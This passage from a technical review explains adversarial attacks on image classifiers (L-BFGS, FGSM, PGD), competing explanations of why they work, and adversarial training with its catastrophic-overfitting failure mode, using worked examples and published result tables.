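| 5.5 | 0.213 | 0 | on the boundary |
| 10 | 0.138 | 0.35 | attack fails |

At c = 1 the perturbation is more than twice as long as necessary, because the distance penalty is small enough that lowering the loss further still reduces the objective after the label has changed. At c = 10 the penalty is so large that the solution stops short of the boundary. The closest adversarial example comes from the largest c that still succeeds, just under 5.5. If the penalty used the unsquared length, the boundary value of c would be 2.35, but the perturbation there would be the same.

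Szegedy and colleagues nevertheless write that they search for the *minimum* c > 0 that gives the target label. This is a slip, because c multiplies the distance. In the example, every positive c below 5.5 succeeds, so there is no minimum, and as c approaches zero the attack pushes every pixel to black or white, which gives a perturbation of length 1. The short distances in the paper's results suggest that they ran the search in the right direction in their experiments.

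The word "minimum" is correct if the constant multiplies the loss instead of the distance. Tabacof and Valle write the problem this way and look for the lowest C that still works. Dividing the objective by c gives their version with C = 1/c, so success in the example requires C above 1/5.5 ≈ 0.18. Comparing two papers therefore requires checking which term the constant multiplies. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) leaves c on the distance but describes raising it until the attack succeeds. In the four-pixel example, a search that started at 10 and went up would never succeed, and one that started at 1 would stop immediately with a perturbation of length 0.49.

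### How the optimiser works

For each c, the attacker must minimise a function of 784 or 3,072 pixel values. Gradient descent uses only the slope, which doesn't determine how far to step. Newton's method also uses the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. In one dimension, it divides the slope by the curvature and steps that far downhill, which would land exactly at the minimum if the function were quadratic.

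For an image with n pixel values, the curvature is an n × n table called the Hessian. Its entries describe how the slope for one pixel changes when another pixel changes. The Newton step is −H⁻¹g, where H is the Hessian and g is the gradient. The Hessian has 784² = 614,656 entries on MNIST and 3,072² ≈ 9.4 million on CIFAR-10. Solving for the step by standard methods takes time proportional to n³, so each of the method's many steps takes about 60 times as long on CIFAR-10 as on MNIST.

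Quasi-Newton methods estimate the curvature from gradients they have already computed. In the four-pixel example with c = 5.5, the slope along the search direction is −3.43 at the start and −1.85 at a distance of 0.1. The slope rose by 1.58 over 0.1, so the curvature is about 15.8. Dividing 1.85 by 15.8 gives a further step of 0.118, which lands at 0.218, close to the true minimum at 0.213.

In many dimensions, let s now stand for the last change in position and y for the change in the gradient. The BFGS method, named after Broyden, Fletcher, Goldfarb and Shanno, updates its estimate B of the Hessian by

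$$B_{\text{new}} = B - \frac{B s s^{\top} B}{s^{\top} B s} + \frac{y y^{\top}}{y^{\top} s}$$

The second term removes the old estimate of the curvature along s, and the third adds the measured curvature. Multiplying by s gives B_new s = y, so the new estimate reproduces the measured change in the gradient.

Ordinary BFGS still stores the whole n × n table. The limited-memory version, L-BFGS, keeps only the last few pairs of s and y. It starts from a multiple of the identity matrix and applies the stored updates to compute each step. Liu and Nocedal describe the method for problems without bounds in *On the Limited Memory BFGS Method for Large Scale Optimization*. Tabacof and Valle keep 15 pairs, which is 23,520 numbers on MNIST and 92,160 on CIFAR-10, about 4% and 1% of the full Hessian.

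The attack also has to keep every pixel between 0 and 1. Byrd, Lu and Nocedal, in *A Limited-Memory Algorithm for Bound-Constrained Optimization*, extended L-BFGS to problems with such bounds, and the result is known as L-BFGS-B. Each iteration has three stages:

- The algorithm follows the downhill direction and stops each pixel that reaches black or white. It goes on along this bent path to the first minimum of its quadratic model, and holds the pixels that are at a limit there fixed.
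- It minimises the model over the remaining pixels and shortens the move if it would take any of them out of bounds.
- It tries the move on the real objective and reduces the step until the objective falls by enough. Then it computes a new gradient and stores a new pair.

The first stage matters on MNIST because most pixels start at or near a limit. A black pixel that the gradient step would darken can't move, so the algorithm leaves it out of the model. The computation per iteration grows in proportion to n, apart from sorting the points at which pixels reach their limits. Byrd and colleagues also discard any pair for which s·y is not sufficiently positive, because the measured curvature can be negative on a non-convex loss, and including it could make the next step go uphill.

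### The whole attack

1. Take a correctly classified image x and a target label t, and start with r = 0.
2. Choose a value of c and use L-BFGS-B to minimise c‖r‖2² + loss(x + r, t) within the box.
3. If the altered image gets the label t, double c and run the optimiser again until it fails. If it doesn't, halve c until it succeeds. This leaves one value that works and a larger one that doesn't.
4. Try the value halfway between them. If it works, save the perturbation and raise the lower value to this point. If it fails, bring the upper value down to it.
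5. Repeat step 4 until the two values are almost equal, then return the shortest saved perturbation.

Tabacof and Valle use the same search with the constant C on the loss. They start C close to zero and double it until the attack succeeds. Each run of the optimiser has at most 150 iterations and starts from the previous run's solution to save time.

The result lies almost on the boundary, so rounding it to an 8-bit image can undo it. Bastani and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the target class's logit exceeded all others by at least 0.15, but rounding still undid 8.3% of the adversarial examples they found in the MNIST training set. A larger margin would have protected more of them, but the attack found far fewer examples when the margin was larger.

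### Distances on MNIST

Szegedy and colleagues attacked six MNIST classifiers. Three were linear softmax classifiers that differed only in weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. Two were sigmoid networks with two hidden layers. The last was a softmax classifier on top of an autoencoder, a network that learns features by reconstructing its input.

The attack reduced every model's accuracy on the training images to 0%. The paper reports the average distance as an RMS distortion, which is the L2 distance divided by 28. For comparison, it gives each model's error rate on images with random Gaussian noise. The standard deviation of the noise is its RMS distortion before any clipping to the box.

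| Model | Test error | Attack, RMS | Attack, L2 | Error, noise 0.1 | Error, noise 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weight decay 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.74 | 5.0% | 15.6% |
| Linear, weight decay 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.10 | 2.80 | 10.1% | 11.3% |
| Linear, weight decay 1 | 20% | 0.14 | 3.92 | 18.3% | 22.7% |
| Two hidden layers of 100 | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.62 | 0% | 5% |
| Two hidden layers of 200 | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.82 | 0% | 4.3% |
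| Autoencoder, 400 units | 1.9% | 0.086 | 2.41 | 0.8% | 3.1% |

The attack fooled the first sigmoid network on every image with an average RMS distortion of 0.058. Random noise almost twice that size fooled it on none, and noise five times that size fooled it on 5%. The linear models already misclassified 6.7%, 10% and 21.2% of the training images without any noise, so their errors under the weaker noise don't show that it was effective. At a standard deviation of 1, the noise made the digits hard for people to read, but half of them still received the correct label. The √n argument for linear classifiers predicts that random noise will fail even at many times the adversarial distance, as it did here.

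The most heavily penalised linear model took the largest perturbations to fool, but it also misclassified a fifth of the test digits, so a large distance to the boundary doesn't by itself make a classifier good. The perturbations that fooled the least penalised linear model were about the same size as those that fooled the sigmoid networks, so adversarial examples can't depend on hidden layers.

*A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) repeated the attack on a network with two hidden layers of 200 units each and got an average distortion of 0.089 over 900 examples, compared with 0.065 in the original experiment. The difference may come from the separately trained networks, the choice of images and targets, or the search. Each figure is only an upper bound on the true average minimum distortion.

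### Transfer to other networks

Szegedy and colleagues also tested the adversarial examples made for each model on the other five. Examples made for the network with layers of 200 units fooled the one with layers of 100 on 20.3% of images, while the rate in the other direction was 6.6%. The highest single rate was 87.1%, for examples made for the linear model with weight decay 0.01 and tested on the one with 0.0001. On average, the examples made for the most heavily penalised linear model transferred best, with error rates of 34% to 76% on the other models. Their perturbations were also more than twice as long as those made for the sigmoid networks, so they would be expected to transfer better.

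Some of the other rates overstate the effect of the perturbations. The same linear model misclassified 21.1% of the examples made for the network with layers of 100 units, but its ordinary training error was 21.2%, so those perturbations had no measurable effect on its error rate.

These models had all learned from the same images. To test whether transfer depended on that, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training images in half. They trained two networks on the first half, one with two hidden layers of 100 units each and the other with hidden layers of 123 and 456 units. On the second half, they trained another network with two 100-unit hidden layers. Then they made adversarial examples for each network from the test images.

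| Error of the 100-100 network trained on the second half | Original size | Enlarged to RMS 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Examples for the 100-100 network trained on the first half | 5.9% | 43% |
| Examples for the 123-456 network trained on the first half | 5.1% | 22% |
| Gaussian noise of about the same size | 2.4% | 2.7% |

The second-half network's error on unaltered test images was 2.1%, so at their original size the perturbations added only 3 or 4 percentage points. Minimum-distance examples are a hard test of transfer because they barely cross one network's boundary, and they stay on the correct side of another network's boundary if it is slightly farther away. A larger perturbation can push the image across both. The 43% error rate is strong evidence that separately trained networks share weaknesses, because noise of the same size had almost no effect.

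Szegedy and colleagues print the enlarged image as

$$x + 0.1\,\frac{x'-x}{\|x'-x\|_2}$$

If the norm is the Euclidean length, this perturbation has an L2 distance of 0.1 and an RMS distortion of 0.1/28 ≈ 0.0036, about 17 times smaller than that of the original perturbation. The formula gives the reported RMS distortion of 0.1 only if the norm is the RMS distortion, in which case the L2 distance is 2.8. The paper also says that the distortion grew by 40%, from 0.06 to 0.1, but this is an increase of about 67%. A decrease from 0.1 to 0.06 would be 40%.

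### CIFAR-10 and the cost of the search

Szegedy and colleagues used MNIST, ImageNet photographs and images from YouTube, but not CIFAR-10. On 64 ImageNet photographs, the average distortion for AlexNet was 0.0065, less than two brightness steps per pixel value.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues later ran the attack on two CIFAR-10 networks and compared it with their own attack, DeepFool. DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current image, steps to the nearest boundary of that linear version, and repeats until the label changes. The distances below are the L2 length of the perturbation divided by the L2 length of the image, and the times are for one image on a 2015 laptop.

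| Network | Test error | L-BFGS distance | DeepFool distance | L-BFGS time | DeepFool time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 0.024 | 0.023 | over 50 s | 1.1 s |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 0.039 | 0.030 | over 7 s | 0.22 s |
| LeNet, MNIST | 1% | 0.25 | 0.20 | over 4 s | 0.11 s |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.7% | 0.12 | 0.11 | over 2 s | 0.05 s |

A uniformly mid-grey CIFAR-10 image has an L2 norm of 27.7, so a relative distance of 0.024 would be an L2 distance of about 0.67. The CIFAR-10 networks needed much smaller relative changes than the MNIST ones. DeepFool found shorter perturbations on average for all four networks, by up to 23%, so L-BFGS did not reach the minimum on any of them.

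L-BFGS was also at least 30 times slower. With ten values of c and up to 150 iterations for each, attacking one image can require 1,500 or more gradient computations. At 50 seconds per image, the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take almost six days on that laptop.

The computation L-BFGS requires also matters for defences. Szegedy and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units each on a mixture of MNIST images and adversarial examples, and kept replacing the adversarial examples with new ones. The test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for weight decay alone and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The error improved only when they also perturbed the outputs of the hidden layers, so they had to run the slow search repeatedly for each layer.

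Another comparison raises doubts about using L-BFGS to measure robustness. Bastani and colleagues attacked a LeNet with 99.08% accuracy on MNIST and counted the test images with an adversarial example within an L-infinity distance of 20/255, or 0.078. L-BFGS-B found one for 1.32% of the images. Their own method found one for 7.15% in about the same time, 1.5 seconds per image. Their method searches only the region around the image where a ReLU network is exactly linear, which turns the problem into a linear program that standard software can solve. L-BFGS-B may have done worse partly because the original attack tries to minimize L2 distance, while the test used L-infinity distance.

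They then trained the network further on adversarial examples from L-BFGS-B. The share of images that L-BFGS-B found vulnerable fell by a quarter, to 0.99%, but the share that the linear program found vulnerable hardly changed, at 6.97%, so the network had mostly learned to resist only L-BFGS-B.

### Dependence on the loss

The result also depends on the loss the attack minimises. Cross-entropy keeps falling after the network predicts the target label, so a badly chosen c produces a confident but unnecessarily distant example, as c = 1 did for the four-pixel image. *LP-BFGS attack* (2022) shows that this effect can be large when a related optimiser can change only 20 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image. With cross-entropy, the attack succeeded on 56% of images at an average L2 distance of 1.8. With an objective from Carlini and Wagner, it succeeded on 60% at a distance of 0.8. The network's average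 confidence in the wrong label was 0.81 with cross-entropy and 0.44 with the other objective, so much of the extra distance raised confidence beyond what was needed for misclassification.

A loss function can also leave the optimiser without a useful gradient. Carlini and Wagner found adversarial examples for every image they tried on defensively distilled networks, where the earlier attacks had mostly failed.

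### The "dense pockets" explanation

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in pockets of such low probability that ordinary test images almost never fall into one. The pockets would nevertheless be dense, like the rational numbers, which have probability zero but lie arbitrarily close to every real number. This could explain how a network does well on test images and still has an adversarial example near each of them, though they said they did not know how often adversarial examples occur.

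The comparison can't be literally true, because if adversarial examples were dense, the minimum distance would be zero for every image. A network's logits change continuously with the pixels, so a class with strictly the highest logit keeps it under all sufficiently small changes. A correctly classified image is therefore surrounded by a small ball of images with the same correct label, and an adversarial example is likewise surrounded by images with the same wrong label. Formal verification has confirmed minimum distances above zero on small MNIST networks.

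Random noise also misses adversarial examples for a linear classifier with a single flat boundary, so pockets aren't needed to explain why it misses them. The attack fooled the linear models in Szegedy and colleagues' MNIST experiments on every image, even though those models have no pockets, since each label's region is convex. Goodfellow and colleagues later proposed that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models.

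Tabacof and Valle made 125 adversarial examples for each of two MNIST classifiers, one linear and one convolutional, and added Gaussian noise with 1/32 to 32 times the variance of the adversarial perturbation. Moving all of the examples out of the adversarial region took noise considerably stronger than the perturbation that had created them, which suggests that they lie in wide regions rather than at isolated points. The unaltered images were much more stable under the same noise.

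## FGSM: one gradient step under an L-infinity budget

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues attacks an image with one gradient computation, while L-BFGS can need more than 1,500. FGSM moves every pixel by the whole budget ε in the direction that should raise the loss, which may or may not change the label. Carlini and Wagner caution that the method is designed for speed, so its perturbations are not minimal.

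### Deriving the step

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, computed at the original image x. For a small perturbation δ, the loss is approximately linear:

$$\text{loss}(x+\delta, y) \approx \text{loss}(x, y) + g\cdot\delta$$

The attacker can't change the first term, so the task is to make g·δ as large as possible with no entry of δ above ε in size. A linear score with weights w poses the same problem, and its solution was ε·sign(w). Putting g in place of w gives FGSM:

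$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x\,\text{loss}(x, y))$$

Under the approximation, the loss rises by ε‖g‖1. For the four-pixel linear classifier, g is a multiple of w, so FGSM returns the exact optimum. For a network, FGSM's solution is only approximate, because the gradient changes as the image changes.

The sign function discards the size of each gradient entry. A pixel with an entry of 0.000001 changes by as much as one with an entry of 5, and only a pixel with an entry of exactly zero stays the same. Small gradients therefore don't weaken the attack unless the computer rounds them to zero.

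For a targeted attack, Carlini and Wagner replace the correct label y with the target t and subtract the step, which lowers the loss for t:

$$x' = x - \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x\,\text{loss}(x, t))$$

With two classes, both formulas give the same perturbation, because lowering one output raises the other. With ten classes, they usually differ. The untargeted step lowers the correct class's output, and any of the other nine classes may end up with the highest output.

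### What clipping does on MNIST

The formula can produce pixel values below 0 or above 1, so the attacker clips the result to the box. The budget and the box both limit each pixel separately, so under the linear approximation the clipped step is still the best one that satisfies both.

On MNIST, clipping cancels much of the perturbation. A black pixel with a negative gradient sign can't get darker, and a white pixel with a positive sign can't get brighter, so neither changes. With ε = 0.25, the other black pixels rise to 0.25 and the other white ones fall to 0.75. Over 80% of the pixels in an average MNIST image are exactly black or white, so if half of them have signs that would push them outside the valid range, about 40% of the image doesn't change.

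Pixels that can't move also reduce the L2 distance. If all 784 pixels move by 0.25, the distance is 0.25 × 28 = 7, the most the budget permits. If 40% of them can't move, it is at most 5.4. L-BFGS needed an average L2 distance of 1.62 to fool the smaller of Szegedy and colleagues' sigmoid networks. An FGSM example at this budget can therefore be several times farther from the original than an adversarial example has to be.

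### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues derived FGSM from their view that adversarial examples exist because deep networks are too linear. Szegedy and colleagues had suspected that excessive non-linearity was the cause.

The first two premises of the argument, discussed earlier, are that the precision of images limits how much each pixel may change, and that these small changes together shift a linear score by an amount that grows with the number of pixels.

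The last premise is that neural networks behave much like linear functions over short distances. ReLU and maxout networks both consist of linear pieces; each maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions of its inputs. Researchers favour these units because they are easy to train, and for the same reason tune sigmoid networks to stay on the nearly straight part of the sigmoid curve. If a network is close to linear over a distance of ε, a step designed to fool a linear function should fool the network too.

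On this account, a perturbation's direction matters more than its exact endpoint. Any sufficiently long perturbation that has a positive dot product with the gradient should fool the model. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by moving an MNIST image of a 4 along the FGSM direction and recording the ten logits. The logits were nearly piecewise linear in ε, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε. Tabacof and Valle's noise tests also suggested that adversarial examples occupy wide regions.

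### How well one step works

All the results below are for MNIST at ε = 0.25.

| Classifier | Error on FGSM examples | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 3s against 7s only | 99% | not given |
| Softmax classifier without hidden layers | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Average of twelve maxout networks | 91.1% | not given |
| MP-DBM, a model trained to represent the images as well as their labels | 97.5% | not given |
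| RBF network | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The logistic regression model misclassified only 1.6% of the unaltered 3s and 7s. FGSM is exact for this model, so its 99% error rate under attack shows how vulnerable a linear classifier can be at this budget. The maxout network did slightly better, perhaps because its loss isn't linear over a distance of 0.25. The images it still classified correctly may well have adversarial examples that a single FGSM step doesn't reach. Averaging twelve networks hardly helped, with an error rate of 87.9% even when the attacker used the gradient of only one of them.

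The RBF (radial basis function) network is the least linear classifier in the table. Each of its outputs is high only near a learned centre and falls off with distance, so the network has low confidence on unfamiliar inputs. Its average confidence was 60.6% on unaltered test images and 1.2% on the adversarial examples it got wrong. It still mislabelled more than half of the adversarial examples, so it isn't immune under this report's definition, though Goodfellow and colleagues count its low confidence as natural immunity. They also tried deeper networks with similar units, but every version that resisted the attack had a high error rate on its training images.

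On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of FGSM examples at ε = 0.1, with an average confidence of 96.6%. The preprocessing gave the input values a standard deviation of about 0.5, so FGSM moved each value by a fifth of a standard deviation. Unprocessed CIFAR-10 pixels have a standard deviation of about 0.25 on the 0–1 scale. If the preprocessing only rescaled them, the budget would be about 0.05 on that scale, or 13 brightness steps. If it also mixed neighbouring pixels, as some common methods do, no single budget on the original pixels corresponds to 0.1. Either way, the result isn't directly comparable with later ones at 8/255.

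Goodfellow and colleagues also used the linear view to explain why different networks often give an adversarial example the same wrong label. They proposed that these networks all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. To test this, they made FGSM examples for a maxout network and gave them to a softmax classifier and an RBF network. When the maxout network and the softmax classifier were both wrong, they chose the same label 84.6% of the time. For the maxout network and the RBF network, the figure was 54.3%.

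If each classifier picked one of the nine wrong labels at random, they would agree about 11% of the time. Both rates are far higher, and the linear classifier matched the maxout network much better than the RBF network did, as the hypothesis predicts. But the RBF network's 54.3% is harder to attribute to linearity. Some digits look alike, so any reasonable classifier might confuse the same pairs.

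### Objections to the linear explanation

Tanay and Griffin (2016) dispute the premise about dimension in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. The effect of the perturbation grows in proportion to n, but so does the original score w·x if the weights and pixels keep the same distributions. Their ratio then stays constant, so a larger image is no easier to attack.

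Tanay and Griffin tested this by enlarging MNIST 3s and 7s from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels and training a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the test digits took an L2 distance of 4.6 at 28×28 and 31 at 200×200, which are RMS distortions of 0.164 and 0.155. The larger images had 51 times as many pixels but needed almost the same change per pixel.

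The experiment rules out resolution alone as a cause, but it doesn't settle the role of dimension in general. Enlarging a digit replaces each pixel with about 51 near-copies whose contributions to the score have the same sign, so the score grows as fast as the perturbation's effect. If the pixels' contributions were independent and averaged zero, the score would typically grow only as the square root of the number of pixels, and the perturbation's effect would outgrow it.

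They also built a linear classifier that has no adversarial examples. Its training data were 100×100 images whose left half is random noise and whose right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier gives no weight to the left half and equal weight to every pixel in the right half. To reach its boundary, an attacker has to turn the whole right half mid-grey, and a person would also place that image between the two classes. Linearity is therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples, even in 10,000 dimensions.

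Tanay and Griffin also doubt that we can infer much about deep networks from the MNIST results for linear classifiers. The perturbations that fool logistic regression on 3s and 7s are plainly visible and resemble the average 3 minus the average 7, whereas those that fool a deep network on ImageNet photographs are faint and look like noise.

They argue instead that the boundary lies close to the data because it is tilted. Images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A classifier can put a large weight on a low-variance direction and still label most images the same way, but an attacker can then cross the boundary by moving an image a short way in that direction. In one of their examples, the variance is 1 in one direction and a millionth in another. Turning the weight vector from 9 to 81 degrees towards the low-variance direction changes only 0.2% of the labels but, by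 their formulas, cuts the typical distance to the boundary to about 16% of what it was. They attribute strong tilting to overfitting and recommend more regularisation, such as a heavier penalty on large weights. Szegedy and colleagues' most heavily penalised linear model did need the largest perturbations, but it was also less accurate.

### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, reject both overfitting and linearity as full explanations. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. With the label y written as +1 or −1, a feature f is useful if it correlates with the label on average. It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation within the budget:

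$$\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

In ordinary training, a classifier learns to use any feature that helps it predict the label, including features that a small perturbation can reverse. Ilyas and colleagues argue that photographs contain many such features, and that adversarial perturbations work by altering them.

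Their main experiment used CIFAR-10. They took each training image, chose a random target class, and perturbed the image by an L2 distance of at most 0.5 so that an ordinary network gave it the target label. They then used the target label as the image's label in a new training set, so a dog perturbed to be classified as a cat was labelled a cat, although a person would still see a dog. A new network trained only on these images labelled 63.3% of the unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training and about 10% for guessing. In a harder version, every class had a fixed wrong label, so the visible content of the images consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new network's accuracy was still 43.7%.

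A second network learned something about real photographs from the perturbations, which is strong evidence that they aren't just meaningless quirks of the first network and that overfitting isn't the whole cause. A little visible information about the target class may have leaked into the images with random labels, but that can't explain the 43.7%, because the visible content in that experiment is misleading. Ilyas and colleagues add that some adversarial examples violate local linearity, and that less linear classifiers haven't proved more robust. They don't claim that fragile features are the only cause, and they cite Nakkiran's construction of adversarial examples from which a network can't learn to classify ordinary images.

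Researchers still dispute how meaningful these features are. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built one CIFAR-10 training set with only fragile features and another with only robust ones, then trained networks on each with supervised learning and with three methods that learn without labels. They divided each accuracy by the same method's accuracy on the original images. The lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.791 for the robust features and 0.307 for the fragile ones. They conclude that fragile features are shortcuts for supervised classification and carry little information that the other methods can use.

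Linearity alone is therefore not a sufficient explanation, since the data and the learned weights determine whether a small perturbation is enough. But the original argument is still right that extreme non-linearity isn't necessary, because linear classifiers can have adversarial examples, and that one straight step fools ordinary networks on most images. The two accounts are also compatible. Fragile features explain why training puts weight on faint patterns, and a nearly linear loss lets an attacker reverse many of those patterns in a single step. Shared features would also explain why a linear classifier and an RBF network give the same wrong label as a maxout network.

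### The basic iterative method and PGD

One step fails when the gradient changes direction before the end of the budget. The remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, credit Kurakin and colleagues with this change, which gives the basic iterative method. They credit Mądry and colleagues with strengthening it through random restarts, which leads to projected gradient descent (PGD). With a step size α, the procedure is:

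1. Start at δ = 0 for the basic iterative method. For PGD, draw each entry of δ at random between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ, and add α times its sign to δ.
3. Clip every entry of δ to between −ε and ε, and every pixel of x + δ to between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. For PGD with restarts, start again from new random points and keep the result with the highest loss.

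The "projection" in PGD's name is the clipping step, which moves δ to the nearest point in the cube that the budget allows. Under L2, the attacker instead takes steps of a fixed L2 length and shrinks δ to length ε whenever it gets longer. Ilyas and colleagues made their perturbations this way, with 100 steps of length 0.1.

To keep the perturbation within ε, the attacker has to clip the total rather than each step. Carlini and Wagner describe the method correctly in words, but their printed formula clips only the individual steps, so their sum could exceed ε.

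A two-pixel example illustrates the benefit of small steps. Let m be the correct class's logit minus the wrong class's, so that the label changes when m falls below zero, and suppose that

$$m(\delta) = 1 - 3\delta_1 - 3\delta_2 + 9\max(0,\ \delta_1 - 0.15)$$

The last term is a ReLU that switches on when the first pixel has risen by 0.15. At the start, raising either pixel lowers m. FGSM with ε = 0.3 therefore raises both by 0.3, but the ReLU more than cancels the first pixel's effect. The attack fails because m ends at 0.55.

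| Steps of 0.1 taken | δ | m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.4 |
| 2 | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.25 |
| 3 | (0.1, 0.3) | −0.2 |

After two steps the gradient for the first pixel has changed sign, so the third step lowers that pixel while the second pixel keeps rising. The label changes within the same budget. A fourth step would raise the second pixel to 0.4, and the projection would return it to 0.3.

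Random starts also help, because the loss can have several local maxima within the budget and the gradient at the original image may lead to a poor one. But running many steps from many starts removes most of FGSM's speed advantage. Wong and colleagues tested their networks with 50 steps of 2/255 from each of ten random starts, or 500 gradient computations per image.

### Training on FGSM examples

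FGSM was cheap enough to use inside training, which had been impractical with L-BFGS. Goodfellow and colleagues minimised the average of the ordinary loss and the loss on an FGSM example, and they made new examples from the current weights throughout training:

$$\tfrac12\,\text{loss}(x, y) + \tfrac12\,\text{loss}\big(x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x\,\text{loss}(x, y)),\ y\big)$$

For logistic regression with labels y = ±1, the worst-case loss has an exact form, because FGSM lowers the correct class's score by ε‖w‖1:

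$$\log\big(1 + e^{\,\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w\cdot x + b)}\big)$$

This resembles L1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖1 to the loss. But here the penalty is inside the exponential, so it fades once the score is well on the correct side, while weight decay applies whatever the score is. For maxout networks on MNIST, adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25, but a weight decay coefficient of just 0.0025 on the first layer was large enough to keep the training error above 5%.

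Adversarial training lowered the maxout network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. It also lowered the test error on ordinary digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network averaged 0.782% over five runs. The trained network's confidence was still high on the adversarial examples it misclassified, averaging 81.4%.

FGSM examples made for the original network fooled the adversarially trained network on 19.6% of images, while examples made from that network's own gradient fooled it on 17.9%. A network's own gradient should give the stronger attack. The difference is small, but it is what one would expect if adversarial training had made the gradient less useful to an attacker without removing all the nearby adversarial examples.

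### Catastrophic overfitting

A network trained on FGSM examples can resist FGSM almost perfectly but have no resistance to PGD. Wong and colleagues call this catastrophic overfitting. They demonstrated it on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 by changing only the starting point and step size of the training attack.

| FGSM examples used in training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy under PGD |
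|---|---|---|
| Start at δ = 0, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, with training stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| Random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

With a start at zero, every entry of the perturbation ends at +ε or −ε, so the network trains only on corners of the cube. A step of 2ε from a random start also puts every entry at the limit, and training fails in the same way. A random start with a step of ε leaves about half of the entries between the limits, and the average size across all entries is 0.75ε. Wong and colleagues suggest that a network trained only on the corners overfits to this narrower set of perturbations. Training with seven PGD steps reached 50.69%, but it took 69 minutes instead of 12.

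The failure is sudden. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) describes a CIFAR-10 network trained on plain FGSM examples. Its robust accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch, or one pass through the training images. When Pan repeated the training and saved the weights every 25 batches, the drop took only 75 batches. In another measurement, taken 100 batches apart, robust accuracy fell from 44% to 11% while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to 0.00, so the training attack no longer pointed towards the adversarial examples.

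This is a form of gradient masking, and even a weak iterated attack can fail to reveal it. After the collapse, robust accuracy under PGD with three steps of 2/255 rose to 86%. The two-pixel example works similarly on a small scale, because the bend in its logits makes one long step fail but not three short ones.

Researchers have proposed several causes of the collapse. The thesis *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) traces it to training examples whose loss *falls* after the FGSM step. A few of these examples appear before the collapse, so they are a plausible early sign. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the network loses almost all the features that several classes share, although this could be a result of the collapse rather than its cause. *Unveiling the Backdoor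 Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a trigger pattern. Here the trigger would be the perturbation that the training attack produces.

Pan compared the weights during the collapse with their running average over recent batches, which stayed robust. Moving in a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robust accuracy. Because the training loss is almost flat along this line, gradient descent does little to move the weights back.

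### Proposed cures

*SORA* (2026) groups the fixes by strategy. Some add random noise before the FGSM step, and one of these increases the noise and skips the clipping. Others adjust the step size during training or add a penalty to keep the loss from becoming distorted near the training images. Pan compares many of them using results from *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026). The figures below are robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that is harder to resist than PGD alone.

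| Training method | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.28% |
| FGSM with a random start | 43.09% |
| More noise, no clipping (N-FGSM) | 47.77% |
| Penalty on misaligned gradients (GradAlign) | 47.99% |
| Penalty on logit differences between clean and perturbed images (NuAT) | 50.10% |
| Pan's method with resets | 50.45% |
| Multi-step PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% |

Plain FGSM gets 37.28% here rather than zero because the benchmark keeps the weights from the epoch with the best robust accuracy on validation images, which usually comes before the collapse. The random start is less reliable than Wong and colleagues' table suggests. Its results had a standard deviation of 5.33 points between runs, compared with 0.41 for N-FGSM. N-AAER, which is N-FGSM plus the penalty on examples with falling loss, got 47.38%, no better than N-FGSM alone.

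Pan's method also penalises differences between clean and perturbed logits, and it resets the weights to their running average whenever robust accuracy on validation images falls more than 8 points below its best value. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the resets and none of four collapsed with them, but three of those four never triggered a reset. If the resets had no effect, all four runs would still avoid collapse about 6% of the time.

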